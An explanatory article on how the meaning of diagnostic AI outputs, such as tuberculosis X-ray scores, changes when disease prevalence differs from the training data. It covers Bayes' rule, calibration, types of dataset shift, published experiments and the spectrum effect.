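# Medical AI where disease prevalence differs from that of its training hospitals

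## Why can the same AI result mean different things in two hospitals?

Diagnostic AI is software that uses data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a blood result or a list of symptoms, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers build it from the records of past patients whose diagnoses they already know. Half of those patients may have had the disease, or only one in a hundred. A hospital that later installs the software may see the disease far more or far less often. The same output will then mean something different there than it did at the training hospital.

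Much of the practical evidence on this problem comes from tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial disease that mainly attacks the lungs, because health programmes already use software that scores chest X-rays for signs of it. This is called computer-aided detection (CAD). According to Rennie Naidoo's allAfrica analysis, *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes* (2026), one South African study screened nearly 10,000 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal this way, and a programme of 33 mobile clinics had covered more than 450,000 people by December 2024. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, report that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends the software for people aged 15 and over in populations where it also recommends systematic screening. WHO attaches conditions to this recommendation and rates the certainty of the evidence as low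 to moderate.

### How an X-ray becomes a flag

AI that reads medical images is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one for tuberculosis, developers give it chest X-rays along with each patient's known diagnosis. The network computes a number for each X-ray, and a training algorithm measures how far that number is from the right answer (1 for tuberculosis, 0 for none) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the X-rays, the developers fix the weights, so a given image then produces the same number in any clinic.

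That number is the score. It commonly runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, like a probability, but it may not be one. To act on it, a clinic needs a threshold, and the software flags patients who score at or above it. In TB screening, a flagged person goes on to a confirmatory test, often Xpert, a rapid molecular test of sputum. An unflagged person usually goes home. Lowering the threshold catches more people with TB but also sends more healthy people for testing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as a decision for the health programme, which has to weigh its own priorities, how common TB is locally and how many confirmatory tests it can run.

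At no point in this sequence does the software receive any information about how common tuberculosis is among the people in the waiting room.

### One tool in three places

Prevalence, or base rate, is the share of a given group of patients who have the disease at the time of testing. Two standard measures of a tool's accuracy are calculated without it, because each covers only people who have the disease or only people who do not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

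A doctor who sees that the software has flagged a patient wants to know whether the patient is ill. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not have it. Each is calculated from a group that includes both sick and healthy people, so both values change with prevalence.

A hypothetical tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity tests 10,000 people in each of three places.

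| Per 10,000 people tested | Prevalence 0.5% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 45 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Flagged, without the disease | 2,985 | 2,700 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged, with the disease | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Not flagged, without the disease | 6,965 | 6,300 | 3,500 |
| PPV | 1.5% | 25% | 75% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 98.4% | 87.5% |

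In all three columns, the tool flags 90% of patients who have the disease and 30% of those who don't. In the first column, healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 199 to 1, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags, and a flagged patient has only a 1.5% chance of having the disease. In the last column, a flagged patient has a 75% chance of having it.

Where disease is rare, the danger is false alarms. A clinic in the first column that treated every flagged person would treat about 66 healthy people for each sick one. The tool can still be useful because it reduces laboratory testing. Testing all 10,000 people would take 200 tests for each case found, while testing only those flagged would take about 67 but miss five patients. The flag causes harm when somebody reads it as a diagnosis, which is one reason WHO, as Nguyen and colleagues describe its guidance, wants the software used in a sequence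 that includes a microbiological test.

Where disease is common, the danger is false reassurance, which is easier to overlook than false alarms. In the first column, about one unflagged person in 1,400 has the disease, so a doctor who trained there could reasonably learn to treat an unflagged X-ray as ruling out the disease. In the last column, one unflagged person in eight has it. If the disease is tuberculosis, that person goes home untreated and may infect others. A hospital that tracked only false alarms would miss this problem, because false alarms are fewest where missed cases are most numerous.

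### Bayes' rule

There is a shorter route to these figures, and it shows exactly where prevalence enters. It works in odds: the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. A prevalence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then takes this form:

odds of disease after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

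When the doctor knows nothing else about a person, the prevalence determines the odds of disease before the result. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the result occurs in sick people as in healthy ones. For a flag, it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. For no flag, it equals (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, here 0.10 / 0.70, or one-seventh.

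A flag from this tool triples the odds of disease at any hospital, so a flagged patient's chance of disease also depends on how common the disease is among that hospital's patients. If 0.5% have it, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 199 to 3 to 199, a 1.5% chance. If 10% have it, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25%, and if half have it, they rise from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. An unflagged result divides the odds by seven, which turns even odds into 1 to 7, a 12.5% chance of disease.

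All of this assumes that a tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every hospital. In practice they may differ, which can substantially change what a result means.

### Scores that look like probabilities

Some tools give the doctor a percentage instead of a flag, but that percentage also depends on how common the disease was among the training patients. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of people with tuberculosis and 30% of people without it. If half the training patients had tuberculosis, three in four of those with the shadow were ill, so the score that fits them best is 75%. If only a tenth had tuberculosis, the best score for the same shadow would be 25%. If a hospital where a tenth of patients have tuberculosis installs a model trained where half did, its doctors will see "75%" for patients with the shadow, although only 25 in 100 of them are ill.

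This problem is called poor calibration. A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that among patients given a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the disease. *Calibration* (2019), an opinion article from STRATOS, an international initiative of statisticians, lists differences in disease frequency between health centres, regions and countries among the causes of miscalibration. An algorithm developed where a disease is common may systematically overestimate risk where the disease is less common.

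According to the article, researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, the ability to give sick patients higher scores than healthy ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score in a hospital would not change it. A model can therefore have an excellent AUC and give the wrong probability for every patient.

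*Calibration* compares two models, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, that estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. On data from 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, their AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham. A health service that compared only AUCs would narrowly prefer Framingham, but Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the customary threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for preventive treatment, and Framingham would select 206. These models forecast illness rather than diagnose it, and local disease frequency may not explain Framingham's overestimates. Whatever the cause, a threshold applied to a miscalibrated score selects the wrong number of people.

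### Where tuberculosis and HIV are common

Few serious diseases vary as much in prevalence from one country to the next as tuberculosis and HIV. Tuberculosis spreads through the air when an infectious person coughs or sneezes, and only a fraction of the people who carry the bacteria ever fall ill. HIV attacks the immune system and, without treatment, leads to AIDS. It also makes people who carry the tuberculosis bacteria much more likely to fall ill, so the two epidemics overlap.

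There were 129 new cases of tuberculosis per 100,000 people worldwide in 2025, according to Shetty (2026), in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, a summary of WHO's latest annual report. Thirty countries accounted for 88% of the cases, and India alone for about a quarter. China's rate was 48 per 100,000, according to 吴 (2026), in *每十万人有48例新发病例，中国结核病发病率不到全球一半*, which used the same WHO data. India's rate was 187 in 2024, according to Deccan Herald's *WHO report says India logged highest number of tuberculosis cases in 2024*. Bond University's *List of countries with a tuberculosis incidence of 40 cases per 100,000* (2025), which uses slightly older WHO figures, lists rates of 182 for Viet Nam, 283 for Zambia, 643 for the Philippines and 664 for Lesotho. The rate is below 10 in Australia and Belgium.

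UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that 32.1 million people are on HIV treatment, 29 million of them in developing countries. These numbers are only a rough guide to where HIV is common, because they also depend on access to medicine. In South Africa, HIV and tuberculosis often occur together. WHO estimates that 235,000 people there fell ill with tuberculosis in 2025, and that 139,000 of them (59%) were living with HIV (Low, 2026, *TB killed 53 000 people in SA in 2025, finds WHO*).

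These national figures are less certain than they appear. WHO's uncertainty range for South Africa runs from 148,000 to 342,000, and Low notes that Thembisa, the leading South African model of the two epidemics, estimates 306,000 for people aged 15 and over alone. In India, WHO is still analysing new surveillance data with the government and expects to update its estimates of tuberculosis trends in early 2027, according to IANS's *Tuberculosis deaths decline 38 pc in India since 2015* (2026).

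### The prevalence that counts is among the patients tested

A country's tuberculosis rate and Bayes' rule are not enough to work out what an AI flag means there, for two reasons.

The published rates measure incidence, not prevalence. WHO's *Tuberculosis* data page defines incidence as the estimated number of new episodes arising in a year per 100,000 people. Prevalence counts everyone who is ill at a given moment, including those who fell ill earlier. Low explains that many people in South Africa whose illness began in 2024 were still ill in 2025, so the number who had tuberculosis at some point in 2025 was substantially higher than 235,000. When rates are steady, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average duration of illness. With 600 new cases per 100,000 people a year, prevalence is about 0.6% if the illness lasts a year on average and 0.3% if it lasts six months.

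The larger obstacle is that hospitals test a selected group of people, not the whole population. Even in Lesotho or the Philippines, the arithmetic above puts prevalence in the whole population near the first column of the table, at around half a percent. It reaches 10% or 50% in a tested group because of how people came to be tested. They came in with a weeks-long cough, or a nurse suspected tuberculosis and ordered the X-ray, or a smaller clinic referred them. A van that X-rays passers-by at a market, an outpatient department that X-rays people with symptoms, and a specialist ward that takes only suspected cases could be within a mile of each other and have prevalences that match the table's three columns.

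Disease prevalence among the patients a hospital tests doesn't depend only on whether the country is rich or poor. *Calibration* gives the example of university hospitals, which may treat more patients with a given condition than regional hospitals in the same country. Referral habits and health policy also change over time, which can change prevalence among tested patients even when the national rate stays the same. Tuberculosis may well be more common among patients at a specialist chest clinic in a country with little of the disease than among people tested in a mass screening campaign in Zambia.

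### Where the training patients come from

Geography matters, but a list of the countries that supplied a model's training data would only partly explain why its results can mean different things in two hospitals. According to allAfrica's analysis, rural and poorly resourced communities may be missing from health data because their members have less access to care, their medical records are incomplete and their clinics' computer systems do not connect. The imbalance is best documented in genetics. Most research on how DNA shapes health has used people of European ancestry, and risk scores built on it can perform poorly in Black African populations. The broader argument about diagnostic tools is based on a conceptual framework rather than a count of datasets, so it gives a reason to expect a skew but does not measure its size.

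How developers choose patients can matter as much as where they find them. A developer collecting X-rays from a hospital archive wants plenty of examples of disease, and may include nearly equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, whatever their proportions in the clinic. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such enriched collections, and those that software vendors assemble themselves, may overstate accuracy compared with real screening, where disease is rarer and its appearance more varied. They add that vendors' collections may contain a disproportionate share of cases that are obvious on an X-ray. In the worked example, the difference in prevalence alone lowers a tool's PPV from 75% on a half-and-half collection to 1.5% in a screening van at 0.5% prevalence. If the van's patients also have milder disease than the archive's, sensitivity may fall as well, and the table's figures would no longer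 apply.

Prevalence does not explain every difference between hospitals, as a heart-disease model described in *Calibration* shows. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients with chest pain at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had obstructed coronary arteries. Other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, 44% of whom had the condition. If only prevalence had differed, then by Bayes' rule the true odds of disease in Innsbruck would have been about 1.75 times the odds the model predicted, and its risk estimates would have been too low. Instead, the estimates were too high and too extreme, so something else about the Innsbruck patients, or about how doctors selected and measured them, must have differed too.

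## What should change, and what should not, when only prevalence changes?

To show that two groups of patients differ in more than prevalence, as with the heart-disease model in Innsbruck, we need to define exactly what it means for prevalence alone to change.

Let X stand for the data the software receives about a patient, such as the pixels of a chest X-ray, and let Y stand for whether the patient has the disease. P(Y) is the prevalence. P(X | Y), "the probability of X given Y", describes how X-rays look among sick people and, separately, among healthy people. Prior shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. The new hospital has a different proportion of sick patients, but the X-rays within each group look like those in the training data. The name comes from "prior probability", the chance of disease before the test. Machine-learning papers also call it label shift, target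 shift or prevalence shift.

Anyone with X-rays from people with and without tuberculosis can produce a pure prior shift by drawing 500 of each for one dataset, then 100 with tuberculosis and 900 without for another. Developers do much the same when they balance their training data. According to Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, over-representing a rare disease causes prior shift even more often than a real change in prevalence does. A model can therefore face prior shift even in the hospital where it was trained.

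### Other ways in which two hospitals can differ

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort the possible differences into five types. Their scheme places the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly and the scanner records imperfectly, between the disease and the image. Treating anatomy and image separately means the scheme can distinguish a change in patients' bodies from a change in the scanner. The tuberculosis examples in this table are hypothetical.

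| Type of shift | What changes | Tuberculosis example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift (prior shift) | The share of patients who are sick | 10% of patients at one clinic have tuberculosis, 1% at another |
| Manifestation shift | How the disease shows itself in the body | Patients at one clinic arrive late, with large cavities in their lungs, and at another arrive early, with faint patches |
| Acquisition shift | How the image records the body | A portable X-ray unit replaces a fixed one |
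| Population shift | Patients' age, sex, diet, genetics and so on | One clinic serves a retirement town |
| Annotation shift | How people label the same image | One hospital's readers count old scars as tuberculosis, and another's do not |

Population shift is roughly what the machine-learning literature calls covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the chance of disease given the data, stays the same. Suppose a calculator estimates heart risk from age and smoking, and a clinic adopts it in a town whose residents are older than those in the town where it was developed. More of the clinic's patients will be at high risk, but a 60-year-old smoker may have the same risk in both towns. If so, a calculator that gave that risk correctly before will still do so.

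Papers use the names for these shifts inconsistently. A new scanner causes acquisition shift in Castro and colleagues' scheme, covariate shift according to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), and conditional shift according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), which uses that term for any change in P(X | Y). *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. It describes a software update to mammography equipment that altered the images and tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests. Anyone watching only the recall rate might have suspected a rise in breast cancer. The group classes this as covariate drift, but it probably wasn't in the strict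 sense, because the same pattern of pixels no longer implied the same chance of cancer after the update.

Rotalinti and colleagues' definition of "target drift" is also broader than prior shift, because it requires only a change in P(Y). It covers both the rise in pneumonia during the COVID-19 pandemic and a hospital's use of different criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Bayes' rule can account for the rise in pneumonia if pneumonia still looks the same, but not for new sepsis criteria, because they change which patients count as having sepsis and therefore what sepsis patients look like.

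A correction designed for prior shift may drastically worsen calibration if the shift actually comes from a change in the images, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024).

### A definition that some papers get backwards

That same preprint misstates the condition for prior shift by defining prevalence shift as a change in P(Y) while P(Y | X) stays the same. A constant P(Y | X) is the condition for covariate shift. In their conference version, Roschewitz and colleagues correctly hold P(X | Y) constant instead. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* attributes the mistaken condition to several earlier works, including one by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, but does not use it. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025)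 correctly describe that older literature as assuming that class frequencies change while the distribution of features within each class stays the same.

This error is substantive, as the lung shadow from the previous section shows. At 50% prevalence, a patient with the shadow has a 75% chance of tuberculosis, and a patient without it has a 12.5% chance. If those two chances stayed fixed, prevalence in any clinic would have to lie between 12.5% and 75%, because every clinic's patients are a mixture of people with and without the shadow. That would rule out a clinic with 10% prevalence. Under prior shift, such a clinic is possible, and the two chances there fall to 25% and about 1.6%.

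Nearly all of the model's probabilities need adjustment in the new clinic, but a developer who accepted the mistaken definition would conclude that none do. The two conditions can hold together only in special cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of data that determine the label with certainty. If an X-ray showed with certainty whether a patient had tuberculosis, prevalence would not affect how to interpret it.

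### Why diagnosis and prognosis behave differently

*Dive into Deep Learning* also explains that prior shift is a reasonable starting assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Tuberculosis damages a lung and the damage shows on an X-ray in the same way whether one person in the waiting room has the disease or 50 do. Castro and colleagues call the general principle the independence of cause and mechanism, meaning that how often a cause occurs gives no information about how it produces its effects.

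Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, works out what this principle implies for a model's performance. The answer depends on whether the model's inputs cause what it predicts or result from it. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the inputs, as when a heart attack causes chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram. In prognosis, which means forecasting a later event, the inputs often cause the outcome, as when high cholesterol contributes to a heart attack years later. Van Amsterdam assumes that two clinics differ only in how common the causes are, and that the causes work the same way at both. Van Amsterdam calls this difference a shift in case-mix, a term that usually also covers the severity of patients' disease and their other conditions.

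In diagnosis, a change in prevalence alone is called prior shift. The distribution of scores among sick patients stays the same, as does the distribution among healthy patients, so sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change. But the probability of disease at a given score changes with prevalence, so calibration fails.

For prognosis, the assumption amounts to covariate shift, and the result is reversed. Patients with the same age, cholesterol and smoking history have the same risk at both clinics, so a model that is perfectly calibrated at one remains so at the other. If the model is wrong for some kinds of patient, its average calibration can change when those patients become more or less common. Discrimination changes because it depends on how far apart patients' risks are. If everyone at a clinic has a risk near one in three, even a perfect model has little basis for ranking them. *Model-Based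 ROC Curve* similarly states that a risk model's discrimination in a new population depends on both the mix of patients and whether the model is valid there.

Van Amsterdam illustrates the contrast with a simulation of three settings. In the diagnostic version, prevalence is 20% in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in hospital. In all three, people with the disease score on average one standard deviation higher on a single test than people without it, so the AUC is always 0.76. A test value halfway between the two averages is equally common among the sick and the healthy. A model developed in the screening setting would give a patient with this value a 20% chance of disease, but in the hospital the true chance is 50%.

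In the prognostic version, the average risk is one in three in both general practice and hospital, but risk varies less among the hospital patients. A model from general practice still gives correct probabilities in the hospital, though its AUC drops from about 0.65 to about 0.61.

The evidence from real models is more limited. Van Amsterdam used a published review of cardiovascular prediction models to compare each model's original AUC with its AUC in later studies. Changes in AUC had about 8.2 times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), which is the expected direction. But only 16 of the 1,170 later studies tested diagnostic models, and they covered just 11 models. The half of the argument about calibration went untested because the review contained no quantitative measures of it.

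If the argument is right, hospitals should interpret some validation results differently. According to van Amsterdam, if a hospital tests a diagnostic tool on its own patients and finds both AUC and calibration unchanged, this shows only that the new setting was not meaningfully different from the old one. An unchanged AUC with changed calibration is better evidence that the tool is robust to change.

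Many diagnostic tools only partly fit the scheme. They may use a patient's age, which can affect the risk of disease but does not result from it. The inputs and the outcome may also share a cause. Smoking yellows the fingers and causes lung cancer, so a model that predicted cancer from yellow fingers could lose both discrimination and calibration in a place with different smoking habits. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence in systematic reviews of diagnostic models, which the next section discusses.

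For medical images, the direction of causation can depend on who supplied the diagnoses for training. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result for a skin lesion would not change, but a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph might. Similarly, TB X-ray software that learns from sputum cultures predicts a cause of the image, whereas software that learns from radiologists' readings predicts an effect of it. Prior shift is a natural assumption only for the software that learned from cultures. Many cases are less clear. A radiologist may have seen the patient's blood tests before writing the report, and an expert's readings may agree so closely with laboratory results that the readings can substitute for them.

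### Which measures move

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a tool classifies correctly, is an average of sensitivity and specificity in which prevalence sets the weights:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

A tool's accuracy is therefore closer to its specificity where disease is rare and closer to its sensitivity where disease is common. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it changes whenever PPV does. The next table shows these measures for the previous section's hypothetical tool, assuming pure prior shift.

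| Measure | Prevalence 0.5% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| PPV | 1.5% | 25% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 70.1% | 72% | 80% |
| F1 score | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

Accuracy changes least of the three, but it is the most misleading where disease is rare. At 0.5% prevalence, a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate and would miss every case. Flores and colleagues warn that comparing accuracy between groups with different prevalences is generally not meaningful, which rules out a common way of checking whether a tool still works in a new hospital.

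Prior shift disrupts calibration in a regular way, because the correct odds for every patient change by the same factor, which is the new odds of disease in the whole group divided by the old. If prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the factor is one-ninth. For a model that was well calibrated at 50%, a score of 90% should now be 50%, a score of 50% should be 10%, and a score of 10% should be about 1%. The order of the patients does not change, so the AUC stays the same. Flores and colleagues explain that AUC measures how an ideally calibrated version of the scores would perform, not how the actual scores do.

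The damage is smallest for tools that are nearly always certain. With the same fall in prevalence from 50% to 10%, a score of 99.9% should become 99.1%, a difference few doctors would notice. Dockès and colleagues note that correcting for prevalence may make little difference when sick and healthy patients are easy to tell apart.

### Thirty image tasks

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters for real neural networks, using 30 public medical image tasks. The images included X-rays, MRI scans, retinal photographs, microscope slides and several kinds of endoscopy. The datasets held between 1,200 and 121,583 images, and 24 of the tasks had just two classes, such as diseased and healthy.

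For each task, the researchers trained a network on 50% of the images, used 10% for validation and calibration, and kept another 10%, with equal numbers from each class, as the development test set. The remaining 30% represented the new hospital. The researchers left out some of these images to vary the ratio of the most common class to the rarest from 1:1 to 10:1, in steps of 0.5, without changing the networks.

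Calibration error generally grew as the class frequencies moved away from those of development. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy for overconfident networks, was not enough to correct this. It divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme but cannot shift them all towards "healthy". A correction that also used the new prevalence kept the error close to zero throughout.

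Cut-offs tuned on the development test set also stopped being the best choice when prevalence changed. A fixed cut-off keeps its sensitivity and specificity under prior shift, but the best cut-off depends on prevalence. To classify as many patients correctly as possible, a tool should flag those who are more likely than not to have the disease. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, that means anyone whose image is more typical of the sick than of the healthy. If healthy patients outnumber sick ones by ten to one, the image has to be more than ten times as typical of the sick. When the researchers recalibrated the networks for the new prevalence and chose the most probable class for each image, the share of wrong decisions fell by an average of 25% compared with using the same rule without recalibration.

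Accuracy and F1 scores from development were also poor guides to performance at the new prevalence. Without recalibration, accuracy at the new prevalence differed from its development value by up to 0.18, and the F1 score by up to 0.46, on scales from 0 to 1. After recalibration, the largest gap in accuracy was wider, at 0.41. This is because recalibration adjusts the network's decisions to the fact that one class is now much more common, so its accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor predictor of its accuracy in the new setting. AUC and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, remained reliable guides.

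Few researchers seem to have taken precautions. Godau and colleagues examined 53 papers, published between January 2020 and early March 2023, that used any of the same datasets, and found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three-quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions, and the team strongly suspects that these picked the class with the highest score. A later journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), again reports severe effects on calibration, cut-offs and performance estimates across 30 tasks.

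These experiments confirm that the theory's consequences are large in practice, but they can't show whether moving software between real hospitals produces prior shift. The researchers created each "new hospital" by discarding images from the same collection, so its sick patients looked like the original ones by design. The class imbalances they tested were also modest compared with those in screening. In a two-class task where the disease is the rarer class, a 10:1 ratio means a prevalence of about 9%, whereas the prevalence in the earlier screening van example was 0.5%.

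### One in a hundred

RARE25, an international competition, dealt with an even lower prevalence. It concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower gullet that arises with chronic acid reflux and raises the risk of cancer. People with the condition have regular endoscopies so that doctors can catch neoplasia (early cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it) while it is still easy to treat. Most of these examinations find none. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 teams from seven countries built software to spot neoplasia in endoscopic images.

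The organisers gave the teams 3,095 training images, of which 158 showed neoplasia, and kept a separate test set hidden. They ranked the entries by PPV at 90% sensitivity, which is the share of flagged images that show neoplasia when the threshold is set so that the software catches 90% of the neoplasia images.

The hidden test set contained 3,232 images with neoplasia and 23,176 without, so about 12% showed disease. To get results for a more realistic ratio of one diseased image to 100 normal ones, the organisers kept all the normal images, drew a small random sample of the diseased ones and calculated the PPV, repeating this 1,000 times. The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, had a PPV of 0.320 on the full test set. At 1 to 100, its median PPV was 0.035, and no team reached 0.04.

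Jaspers and colleagues write that performance "degraded substantially" under realistic prevalence. Bayes' rule accounts for nearly all of the winner's drop in PPV. In the full test set, the odds of disease were 3,232 to 23,176, or 0.139. The winner's PPV of 0.320 is equivalent to odds of 0.47, so a flag multiplied the odds of disease by about 3.4, which is its likelihood ratio. When the odds of disease are 1 to 100, the same ratio raises them from 0.01 to 0.034, giving a PPV of about 0.033. The reported median was 0.035, and the small difference probably comes from the resampling.

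The software was no worse at telling diseased images from normal ones at the lower prevalence. Its sensitivity was 90% and its likelihood ratio was 3.4, which gives a specificity of about 73% in both calculations. Among 10,000 normal images and 100 diseased ones, it would correctly flag 90 of the diseased images and raise about 2,670 false alarms, roughly 30 for each true detection. To keep its PPV of 0.320 at this prevalence, it would have needed a specificity of about 98%.

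Another team's entry, from the University of Tokyo, had an average AUC of 0.946 on held-out portions of the training images but only 0.771 on a separate development set. Prior shift does not change the AUC, apart from sampling error, so a change in prevalence could not have caused a fall this large. The competition's training images came from two Dutch medical centres, while 12 centres contributed to its validation and test images, and the team attributed the fall to differences in imaging conditions and between centres. The 0.946 may also have been too high, because the team had only 158 diseased images for both training and testing.

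## Do accuracy figures really stay the same where a disease is more common?

Medical students learn that predictive values change with prevalence but that sensitivity and specificity do not. A teaching article, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021), advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes" and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts. Anyone who assumes pure prior shift also treats them as stable. The assumption fails if the sick or healthy people at a new hospital differ from those in the training data, as they often do where the disease is more common.

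Doctors call the resulting variation in a test's performance the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) trace the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein and say that people who interpret accuracy figures still often overlook it.

### How sick the sick patients are

Sensitivity is an average over everyone who has the disease, so it depends on what share of them have advanced disease. Suppose TB X-ray software flags 95% of people with advanced tuberculosis and 60% of people with early tuberculosis, in both a hospital and a screening van. If four-fifths of the hospital's tuberculosis patients have advanced disease, the software's sensitivity there is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If only one-fifth of the people with tuberculosis at the van do, its sensitivity there is 67%.

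A simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues shows that severity and prevalence can rise together. One of their examples is diabetes, which they define as a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. Measurement error is most likely to change the diagnosis of people whose true value is close to 7. The researchers simulated a population with a bell-shaped spread of true values, then moved the whole curve up or down. Moving it up makes the disease more common. It also puts a larger share of the sick well above 7 and a larger share of the healthy just below it, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Across the simulated prevalences, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% and likelihood ratios varied tenfold.

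Using the right prevalence does not solve this problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who finds two reports on a new test for bacterial infection. One compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The other tested a cross-section of the general population, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. About 10% of the doctor's patients with symptoms of bacterial infection have one. By Bayes' rule, a patient who tests positive then has a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and a 50% chance using the second's.

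### What else the healthy patients have

Accuracy studies count anyone without the disease being tested for as "healthy", including people with other diseases. Suppose software for detecting tuberculosis flags 10% of people with clear lungs and 60% of people with some other lung disease. Its specificity is 85% where one in ten of the people without tuberculosis has another lung disease, and 65% where half of them do. Scars from past tuberculosis can cause such false alarms, and HIV can change how tuberculosis itself looks on an X-ray.

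Few medical signs are specific to one disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that doctors measure to help diagnose heart failure. Kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs can also raise it, so the test should produce more false alarms in a kidney clinic than among otherwise healthy people. They also cite research on exercise tests for coronary artery disease, in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in people with higher pressure.

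### A disease the model cannot name

A diagnostic model can output only the labels its developers gave it. Three of the best-known public collections of chest X-rays are ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, CheXpert from Stanford University and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital. The standard labels of all three include pneumonia but not tuberculosis. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR also have a label for "lung opacity", meaning an abnormally white area of lung. PadChest, from Spain, and VinDr-CXR, from Viet Nam, have a tuberculosis label.

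The model's output for a tuberculosis patient's X-ray then depends on its design. A model that scores each finding separately may correctly report an opacity without naming the disease. A model that divides 100% among the diseases on its list gives tuberculosis no probability, and pneumonia may get most of the total because it looks similar. Correcting for prevalence can't help, because the correction multiplies the probability of each listed disease by a factor, and tuberculosis isn't on the list. A doctor who trusted the answer might prescribe antibiotics for ordinary pneumonia while the tuberculosis progressed.

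A local accuracy test could miss this error. If the hospital sorts its own diagnoses into the same list, it may file tuberculosis under pneumonia, and the model's wrong answer will count as right.

According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026), COVID-19 had no code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on those records would have learned to label COVID-19 as pneumonia.

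### Prevalence and accuracy across thousands of studies

Researchers have reanalysed published meta-analyses, each of which combines many studies of a test, to see whether, and by how much, sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. Every study provides all three figures. The two main comparisons excluded case-control studies, in which the study's own researchers decide how many sick people to include.

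The earlier comparison, from 2013, covered 416 studies in 23 meta-analyses. In eight of the 23, prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity, specificity or both. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every one-point rise in prevalence. Sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

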